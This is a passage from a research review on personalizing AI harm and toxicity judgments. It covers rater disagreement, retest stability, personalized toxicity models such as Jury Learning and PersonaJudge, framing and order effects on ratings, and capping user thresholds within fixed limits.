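Gordon and colleagues call the label a rater would usually give a comment the primary label, and the chance that any single label differs from it the flip rate. The average flip rate for the Jigsaw raters is 12.2%, by the same formula that gave 15% for the hate-speech raters in the 2023 retest. They point out that a model that correctly predicted every primary label would still be wrong that often, so the ceiling is about 88% accuracy. The ceiling could be lower, because the formula assumes that raters are equally unsure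 about all comments that divide opinion to the same degree.

On comments where raters split about 60 to 40, they changed 29.1% of their labels when they saw the comment again. This makes it possible to repeat the previous section's subtraction with far more data. Raters matched themselves 70.9% of the time on these comments, and two different raters would match 52% of the time:

lasting share = (70.9 − 52) / (100 − 52) = 39%

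The two small retests of crowdworkers gave 28% and 19%. But the Jigsaw figure may be too high because repeated items often serve as attention checks and can appear soon enough for raters to remember their first answer.

Gordon and colleagues mainly wanted to show how poorly a single label represents individuals. Correcting for flips shrinks a 40% minority on a comment to about 35%. They then tested an ideal classifier that always gives the majority label. They scored it with ROC AUC, which measures how well a classifier separates toxic from harmless items (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The classifier scored 0.73 against individuals' primary labels and caught 49% of the cases in which a person's primary label was "toxic." Without the correction it scored 0.70, so by this estimate noise accounts for only a small part of the shortfall.

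That leaves room for personalization, which Gordon and colleagues attempted on datasets without repeated ratings. They used a technique from film recommendation that predicts a rater's label from the labels of people who tend to agree with them. It was wrong on 22.2% of the labels withheld from it, compared with 12.2% for a perfect predictor, a limit estimated from repeated ratings. It is rare to be able to compare predictions for individuals with such a limit. But the comparison doesn't include how often the majority label would have been wrong, so it doesn't show how much the technique learned about individuals.

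### Models of 17,280 people's toxicity ratings

Much of the later work uses the ratings from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the 2021 study that fitted a personal cutoff to each rater. Five people rated each of 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Each person rated about 20 comments in a survey that took a median of 13 minutes. The researchers chose many comments of the kind that had divided people in a pilot, yet 53% of the ratings were "not toxic."

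In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict each of these raters' judgments separately. A moderator can then choose a jury, such as six women and six men, and see how it would probably judge a new comment. The model combines a language model's representation of the comment with numerical profiles of the rater and the rater's groups. The test used 24,545 ratings of 5,000 comments that were new to the model. A standard model that made the same prediction for everyone had an average error of 0.90 points. Adding information about groups, such as race, gender and politics, lowered the error to 0.81, and adding the individual rater lowered it further to 0.61, a reduction about twice as large.

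Two later studies used the same data. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) gave a language model each rater's demographics and survey answers, such as whether the rater considers toxic content a problem. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) added the rater's other ratings.

| Study | Average error from the text alone | Average error with information about the rater | Gain |
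|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues, 2022 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Fleisig and colleagues, 2023 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Jaggi and colleagues, 2024 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The studies' baselines differ almost as much as their gains from personalization. The gain in *Jury Learning* would be about half as large if measured from the best text-only model, although the studies may have tested on different comments. Personalization looks better when compared with a weak consensus model, as it did on PluriHarms.

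Much of the gain could come from predicting how each person uses the scale. Suppose someone rates 18 of 20 comments 0 and the other two 2, while a consensus model predicts 1 for every comment. The consensus model misses by 1 point each time. A personalized model that always predicts 0 for this person misses by only 0.2 points on average, even though it can't identify which comments they object to. Gordon and colleagues mention that moving a standard model's scores up or down by a fixed amount for each rater makes its predictions far more accurate. None of the three studies reports how much its model improves on this kind of adjustment, so the gains do not show that the models learned what each person objects to.

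There is no estimate of the ceiling for these data either. Two quite different systems both scored 0.61, which might mean that they were close to the limit or that 20 ratings per person are too few to do better. Jaggi and colleagues also tried to learn a profile of each rater with a recommendation technique, but this barely improved on their baseline (0.80 compared with 0.81).

Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, trained a language model on between 50 and 400 examples labeled by 10 of the Jigsaw raters and compared it with a model given only a few examples in its prompt. Training helped more as the number of examples grew, and they concluded that a rater's view would be hard to learn from fewer than about 100. When they tested the model on a different group of 10 expert raters, the benefit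 shrank as training increased, apparently because the model had learned something specific to the original raters or their dataset.

### The Learning With Disagreements competition

Learning With Disagreements is a series of competitions in which teams build models from individual raters' labels. The second edition, *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, included hate speech, misogyny and offensive language, but it scored systems on how well they predicted the spread of raters' answers to each item, rather than each rater's answer. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues, 2023) describes an entry that predicted individual raters' labels as a step toward predicting the spread. The system did poorly on the datasets in which raters held distinct opinions, where modeling individuals should help most.

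The third edition also scored predictions for individuals, but none of its tasks concerned harm. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) compared the entries with a baseline that always gives the most common label in the training data. The error below is essentially the share of wrong labels for irony and inference. For sarcasm and paraphrase, it is the average distance between the prediction and the rater's answer, as a share of the scale.

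| Task | Number of raters | Error of the commonest label | Error of the best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply sarcastic? | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Is the reply ironic? | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

The large gains on the last two tasks are hard to compare with the others because the leading systems also used the raters' written explanations for their labels. Detecting irony is the task closest to judging offensiveness, since it often depends on guessing what the writer meant. Only the winning system did significantly better than the baseline on irony, and it cut the error by less than three percentage points. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of raters made the task difficult. But each rater gave about 186 labels on average, far more than most users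 would give a product.

A good consensus model could also beat this baseline without any knowledge of individuals. Better evidence comes from tests in which teams removed parts of their systems. The winning team found that examples of a rater's past labels produced large gains, while demographics made almost no difference. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-place system, which gave a language model 10 examples from each rater. A person's past answers therefore help predict their next ones, at least for sarcasm and similar judgments. The competition did not report a ceiling on performance, and the organizers of both editions said that the usefulness of modeling individual raters needs more thought.

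### PersonaJudge

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict individual people's judgments of AI replies. Of 32 professional annotators, 21 compared pairs of replies for harmlessness and 21 for helpfulness, with 10 doing both. Each person judged 100 pairs per task from an Anthropic dataset, choosing reply A, reply B or neutral. They then watched a replay of their on-screen actions and explained their reasoning aloud.

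For each person, He and colleagues kept 60 judgments for testing and drew examples from the other 40. They gave a language model one, two, four or eight examples. The model first predicted whether the person would have a preference on a new pair and, if so, which reply they would prefer. Some versions added the person's spoken reasoning, a record of their clicks and mouse movements, or both. With four language models, this made 64 versions for each task. The table shows the share of judgments predicted correctly.

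| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Language model with no examples | 0.452 | 0.496 |
| Average of all 64 versions | 0.480 | 0.510 |
| Recommended version: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight examples with reasoning | 0.581 | 0.558 |

Spoken reasoning helped the most, and the record of clicks usually worsened predictions. The recommended version beat the same model without examples by 9.9 points on harmlessness. That figure is probably too high, because He and colleagues chose this version after comparing all 64 on the same test judgments.

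Examples from anyone can help a model by showing it what the task is. To control for this, He and colleagues took the predictions the system had made from other people's examples and scored them against the target person's judgments. On harmlessness, accuracy was 0.477 with a person's own examples and 0.450 with other people's. A person's own examples had no advantage when the system was given only one, but with eight the accuracies were 0.501 and 0.460. On helpfulness, the overall accuracies were 0.515 and 0.471. This is good evidence that the examples contained information particular to the person, though it raised accuracy by only three to four percentage points.

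A much simpler rule did about as well on harmlessness. The next table covers the items on which at least two of the three raters agreed.

| Prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's commonest label | 0.451 | 0.343 |
| The person's own commonest label | 0.502 | 0.464 |
| PersonaJudge, average of all versions | 0.490 | 0.527 |
| The majority label of the three raters | 0.798 | 0.767 |

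On harmlessness, always guessing each person's most common label was slightly more accurate than the average version of PersonaJudge. This may be partly because the examples for the first step were split evenly between neutral judgments and preferences where possible, so they did not show how often each person chose neutral. Raters chose neutral for 43.9% of the harmlessness pairs, but PersonaJudge predicted neutral for only 35.6% of those pairs. Telling the model how often each person usually chose neutral might have helped more than adding examples.

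The majority label looks far better than either, but its score is inflated because the person's own vote is one of the three. On harmlessness, 20.2% of the judgments differed from the majority. Each split item has exactly one dissenter among its three raters, so 60.6% of items were split two to one and 39.4% were unanimous. Now take away the vote of the person whose judgment is to be predicted. On a unanimous item, the other two votes still give the right answer. On a split item, they agree on the wrong answer if the person was the dissenter. If not, they disagree with each other, and choosing between them at random is right half the time:

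accuracy = 0.394 + 0.606 × (2/3) × 0.5 = 0.60

The same calculation gives 0.53 for helpfulness. So two other trained people's judgments of the same replies predict a person's judgments with an accuracy of about 0.60 on harmlessness, not 0.80. PersonaJudge is still much less accurate than this on average, but on helpfulness it does about equally well (0.527) without using anyone else's judgment of the item.

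He and colleagues also looked at the items on which a person disagreed with the majority. For harmlessness, the system predicted the person's label on 36.7% of these items. Predicting the majority label would always be wrong on them, but guessing at random among three labels would be right on 33.3%. The system also departed from the majority more often when the person did. This could happen without any knowledge of the person, because people can dissent only on items that raters disagree about, and those are probably harder for a model too. The control with other people's examples is the more convincing evidence.

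### Strictness, personal patterns and the missing ceiling

A person's habits in using the labels seem to carry over from one kind of judgment to another. Among the 10 people who did both PersonaJudge tasks, those who often chose neutral for helpfulness also tended to choose it for harmlessness (a correlation of 0.73). The system's accuracy in predicting a person's judgments on one task was only weakly correlated with its accuracy on the other (0.18). Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but these results fit the view that the stable part of a person's judgments is mostly a general way of answering.

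To measure how much a model gains from learning a person's particular pattern of judgments, a study would have to compare three predictions for each person: the consensus, the consensus adjusted for the person's usual gap from it, and the full personalized model. The gain from the first to the second reflects how strict the person is or how they use the rating scale, and any further gain reflects a personal pattern. The second prediction is hard to beat when it is made with partial pooling. On PluriHarms, the best personalized model's error was at least 3.8 points below the lowest error possible when the same prediction is used for everyone. With the invented variances, knowing each person's usual gap would by itself lower the error by 2.6 points.

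Researchers also need repeated ratings to judge how good a model's result is. Suppose a model explains 20% of the variance in people's departures from the consensus. Among the crowdworkers in the 2023 hate-speech retest, about 28% of that variance would be stable, so the model would have captured most of the stable part. Among the Slovenian annotators, 48% would be stable, so the model would have missed more than half of it. With the same accuracy, developers might have reason to stop collecting data in the first case but to build a better model in the second.

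Of the studies in this section, only *The Disagreement Deconvolution* has a ceiling based on repeated ratings. He et al. acknowledge that they did not ask their raters to judge anything again after a delay, which would have provided such a ceiling. Each judgment took just under a minute, not counting the spoken explanations, so repeating the 60 test items on another day would have taken each rater about an hour.

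## Whether a steady judgment is a good target

Retests measure how often people change their answers, but not whether the changes are mistakes. Someone who stops finding a joke harmful may have misread it the second time, or may have learned that its author belongs to the group it mocks. An answer that never changes can also be a poor guide for a model if the user misunderstands the question or if other people would suffer the harm.

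### Why people change their answers

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that nobody criticizes a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next. Someone who calls capital punishment immoral one day and acceptable the next seems inconsistent, unless they have a reason for the change. Harm ratings can resemble either case. Finding a joke distasteful is close to a matter of taste, but two opposite judgments about whether an answer could get someone hurt can't both be right.

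Different causes of change call for different responses from a personalized model.

| Cause | Example | How to recognize it | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | The user misreads a word | The next answer is the usual one again | Ignore the odd answer |
| Mood or tiredness | The user is irritable and flags everything | All ratings from that sitting shift | Discount the sitting |
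| Wording or order | A request sounds worse after several mild ones | The change recurs when the wording or order does | Average over several versions |
| Change of mind | A friend's argument persuades the user | The new answer lasts | Follow the new answer |
| Events | The joke is about plane crashes, and one happened yesterday | Many people change at once | Update the consensus too |
| Setting | The joke is fine among friends but not at work | The answer depends on where the user is | Learn a rule for each setting |

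Two ratings are too few to tell most of these apart. If a user scores a request 20 and later 70, a third score of 20 suggests that the 70 was a lapse, while another 70 suggests a change of mind. A system that updates after every answer adjusts before there is enough evidence to tell which happened. In the hate-speech filter of Gajewska and colleagues, each flag from an experienced user moves the threshold a tenth of the way toward the flagged item's severity, so a user who had changed their mind would need seven such flags to move it halfway. Giving each flag more weight would make the filter adapt faster to changes of mind, but also to lapses.

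Accidental choices seem to be rare, and most people who departed from their usual answer evidently meant to. In the larger kidney experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, participants had to confirm each choice or go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials, even though 12–14% of their choices on the controversial pairs differed from their usual choice.

### A consistent rule that looks like noise

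Suppose a user always scores a crude joke 20 when it appears in a chat with friends and 70 in a work channel, and sees it equally often in both. The table shows how these ratings look to an analyst who treats scores above 50 as "harmful."

| | Setting not recorded | Setting recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 45 | 20 with friends, 70 at work |
| Typical distance from the average | 25 points | 0 |
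| Same verdict on two random occasions | 50% | 100% within each setting |

If the setting is ignored, the user's verdicts repeat no more often than chance. The variance model would count all of this variation as instability, and a developer might conclude that the user has no opinion and use the consensus instead. A model that predicted the average of 45 would be off by 25 points every time.

A retest can also make a judgment look steady when it actually depends on the setting. If the user rates the joke twice in the same online survey, the ratings will match, but they might not predict what the user wants at work. In most of the retests described earlier, people rated texts in a single artificial setting, so the results could have missed this dependence.

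Some effects of setting are common to most people. Sang and Stanton describe a study by Cowan and Hodge in which participants found hate speech in public more offensive if its target argued back than if the target stayed silent. In private, the reverse was true. A model should account for such effects for everyone, and personalize only where a user's rule differs from the usual one. To find those differences, an investigator would need at least two ratings of each item in each setting from each person. With 30 items and two settings, that is 120 ratings per person.

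Another approach is to test whether a person's rule is stable, even if some of their answers change. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. For comparison, the researchers generated choices from a fixed rule that put waiting time first, then elderly dependents, and so on. Models fitted to those choices agreed on only 88.6% of pairs, because a session had too few choices to determine the rule exactly.

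The 79.6% is therefore closer to perfect consistency than it looks. The true difference between the same person and different people is probably larger than six points, because the models used to compare people drew on all their sessions and so had more data. Still, real participants fell well short of the artificial one. Unrecorded settings can't easily explain that gap, because the task described every relevant detail of the patients and stayed the same throughout.

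### Effects of wording and order

A framing effect occurs when people judge the same facts differently depending on how they are described, such as a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on how positive and negative descriptions affect moral judgments. When different people saw the two descriptions, their average judgments differed by 0.50 standard deviations. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results reduced the difference to 0.22. In the invented example, ratings of the same item have a standard deviation of about 24 points, so a 0.22 difference would be about five points.

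A small difference between group averages can hide many changes in individual judgments. Suppose 60% of one group calls an action wrong when it is described one way, and 50% of another group calls it wrong when it is described another way. If everyone had judged both versions, the share of people who changed their answer could be anything from 10% to 90%. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, point out that all earlier studies had compared different people. They tested four types of framing effect on the same people, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

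The evidence does not show that just any trivial cue can change a person's moral judgment. According to the Experimental Philosophy Blog, research on framing has held up well, but research on priming, which claimed that barely noticeable cues shift people's judgments, has failed badly in replications.

The method of asking matters too, as it did for Slovic's gamblers. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 people. When participants judged two actions separately, they thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one person indirectly to save a few. When they judged the actions side by side, they ranked them the other way round. Harm ratings could reverse in the same way, so a user's scores for single replies might suggest a different profile from their choices between pairs, even if each set of answers was perfectly repeatable.

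The best experiment on how task design affects ratings of offensive text is in *Annotation Sensitivity*, by Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023). They randomly assigned 917 people in the United States to one of five layouts for labeling the same 3,000 tweets. When both labels were on one screen, people called 26.8% of the tweets hate speech and 51.6% offensive. When they judged all their tweets for hate speech first and for offensiveness afterward, the figures were 33.5% and 54.4%. Kern and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people called 46.6% of tweets hate speech when asked about hate speech first, but 39.3% when asked about offensive language first.

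Nobody labeled the same tweets in two layouts, so the experiment can't show how many individuals would have changed their answers. But the averages differed enough that a user who calls 30% of these tweets hate speech is stricter than average by the first layout and more lenient than average by the other. If a product personalizes by comparing a user's ratings in one format with a consensus collected in another, an effect of the layout can look like the user's general leaning.

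In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) used the same labels to study how a tweet's position in a batch of 50 affected its labeling. Annotators were 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the last tweet hate speech than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it offensive. Beck and colleagues suspect tiredness or boredom, but could not test this.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears. About 15 people saw each tweet in the same position, so an especially hateful tweet near the start of a batch affects about 15 labels at once. The reported margins of error match those you would get by treating all 44,550 labels as independent. If labels of the same tweet correlate at about 0.3, roughly the agreement among crowdworkers in the 2023 retest, the true margins are more than twice as wide. The effect on offensiveness would still be statistically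 significant, but the effect on hate speech would not.

A person's rating may depend more on what they have just read than on how far they are into the batch. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they gave the next texts lower scores than they might have otherwise. Randomizing the order for each rater evens out this effect in the consensus, but it remains in each person's individual ratings. A user who flags a joke after an hour of harmless posts might have let it pass after an hour of worse ones.

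### Steady misreadings

A user can give the same answer across settings and wordings and still mean something different from what the developer thinks. Ghafouri and colleagues use the example of a "helpful" reply, which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. "Harmful" could likewise mean likely to injure someone, upsetting to read or against the rules. A rater who always takes it to mean upsetting will consistently give a polite request for poison a low harm score.

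Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such disagreement calls for a better question, while real differences in values may call for personalization. Consistency checks can't distinguish the two. Psychologists instead test for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying view give the same answers, whatever group they belong to. The test requires several questions about each view, such as whether a post threatens people, attacks them or encourages violence. For each question, the analyst assumes:

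answer = intercept + loading × view + error

The loading is how strongly the answer depends on the person's view, and the intercept is the expected answer from someone whose view is at zero. The analyst first fits the model to each group separately, then forces more and more of it to be the same in both groups. If a step makes the model fit significantly worse, the groups differ in the part that step forced to be the same.

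| Level of invariance | What must be the same | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | The groups divide up the subject differently |
| Weak | Loadings | A question reflects the view more closely in one group |
| Strong | Intercepts | People with the same view give different answers |
| Strict | Spread of the errors | Answers are more scattered in one group |

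Sang and Stanton applied this test to their hate speech survey, comparing 143 people aged 18 to 33 with the 27 who were older. Forcing the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal across the two groups barely changed the model's fit (p = 0.36 and 0.82). Forcing the spread of the errors to be equal made the fit much worse (p = 0.00003). They conclude that older people hold different beliefs about violent content and groundless accusations. But an unequal spread of errors only means that one group's answers were more scattered. The test showed no sign that the questions meant different things to older and younger people, though with 27 people in one group and only two posts, it could easily have missed a difference.

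A test that compares groups also can't show what a single user means by "harmful," and asking the user is simpler. Interviews with the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues showed that two of them had been applying different standards on the same scale. Repeating the ratings would not have explained this.

A developer could also define the term, but the definition may change the opinions the developer is trying to measure. Sang and Stanton cite a study in which annotators who saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct partly adjusted their opinions to match it. Their agreement was still low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29. A strict definition is therefore more useful to a developer who wants people to apply a policy than to one who wants to learn what each user thinks.

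### When other people would bear the harm

Suppose a user understands the question perfectly and every week gives a score of 5 to a request for a fast, quiet way into someone else's house. The judgment is stable and personal, but it gives a model no reason to answer the request, because the user can accept risks only for themselves, not for whoever lives in the house.

Who bears the harm depends partly on what the system does. A filter that hides posts from one user mainly affects that user, so the user's tolerance for insults is a good reason to show more of them. But if a model writes insults that the user then posts, other people have to read them. With requests about self-harm, the harm would fall on the user, but a low harm score may come from someone in a crisis who would judge the request differently a week later. Ghafouri and colleagues raise a related concern that health assistants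 could learn to say what comforts patients in the moment instead of what helps them over time.

One response is to personalize within fixed limits:

threshold applied = the lower of the user's threshold and the fixed limit

The model described earlier normally refuses requests with a consensus harm score above 60. A lenient user's personal threshold was 77, and a user who is strict to the same degree would have a threshold of 43. If personal thresholds were capped at 60 for requests that could hurt others, the lenient user's threshold for those requests would drop to 60 and the strict user's would stay at 43. The cap could be much higher for content that affects only the user. Under this rule, a bad estimate of a user's leaning could make the model too cautious about risks to others, but never less cautious than its default.

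OpenAI follows a similar principle in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2026 revision, OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old one and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). Users can explicitly override some of the other principles, and context can implicitly override weaker defaults.

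The revision also covers what a model should infer from earlier conversations. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adapt to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of the current request. That is sensible advice for a system that has seen a user flag only one joke. But this is an aim, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec." Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for hard cases.

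The case for personalizing within limits is strongest for content that only the user will see. Other people's opinions matter little there, and a single standard will annoy lenient users and upset strict ones. The main argument against this approach is that people also disagree about where the limits should be. People who disagree about whether a racist joke is harmful will often disagree about whether it harms anyone when one person reads it alone. Setting limits for everybody therefore still requires a consensus or a policy decision.

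Ratings are also easy to manipulate. A user who wants a forbidden answer can consistently give everything a low harm score, and would then appear on a retest to have unusually stable preferences. Fixed limits contain the damage, but they also restrict personalization to lower-stakes cases. That makes it harder to justify collecting hundreds of ratings from each user.

### Asking users what they want

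A developer can avoid much of this inference by letting users choose their own settings. ChatGPT's switch for sensitive content works this way, and so does the blocking method of Zhang and Zhang. A setting takes seconds to choose and records the user's decision, whereas a profile inferred from ratings is a guess the user may never see.

The evidence that people's general preferences last is encouraging but limited. Nearly all participants in PRISM-X still endorsed their own general statements after two years, but that was an easy test. A general preference also doesn't settle hard cases. For example, a user who blocks "racist content" may not be sure whether a particular joke counts.

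In such cases, the model could ask the user. The kidney experiment suggests that an immediate "Are you sure?" would achieve little, because participants almost always confirmed their choice. A second rating a few seconds later would also reflect the same mood and misreading, so asking again on another day would be better.

The system would also need a rule for when to ask. In the kidney experiment, choices were less stable when a participant valued the two patients almost equally. On the controversial pairs, stability correlated at 0.43 with the difference in value, though the value estimates partly relied on the repeated choices, which probably inflates the correlation. Still, the result supports asking mainly about close calls. If item scores in the invented example follow a bell curve, about a fifth of them lie within five points of a threshold of 60. Asking about all of them would mean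 a lot of interruptions, although far fewer requests in ordinary use would be that close to the threshold.

A more ambitious alternative is to follow the judgment a user would make after thinking it over. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, such as regret over an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. On this approach, a model could ask a user who keeps flagging news about a war whether they want to avoid the subject or only the graphic pictures, but it should not decide for them.

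Reflection sometimes changes people's judgments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which people changed their minds after hearing a strong counterargument or noticing that a judgment conflicted with a principle they held. These people had a reason to change their minds, unlike most of those whose judgments changed in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's own retest. But if an AI model prompted this reflection, it would choose which considerations to raise, and a different selection might lead the same user to a different conclusion.

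Long reflection does not seem to protect people from effects of wording and order either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested professional philosophers on familiar moral dilemmas and found that even expertise on those issues did not reduce either effect. If people who have studied these dilemmas for years are still influenced by how they are presented, a minute's thought is unlikely to make a user's judgment of a joke independent of how the model asks. A developer who relied on reflective judgments would have to retest them on another day and with different wording, just like ordinary ratings.
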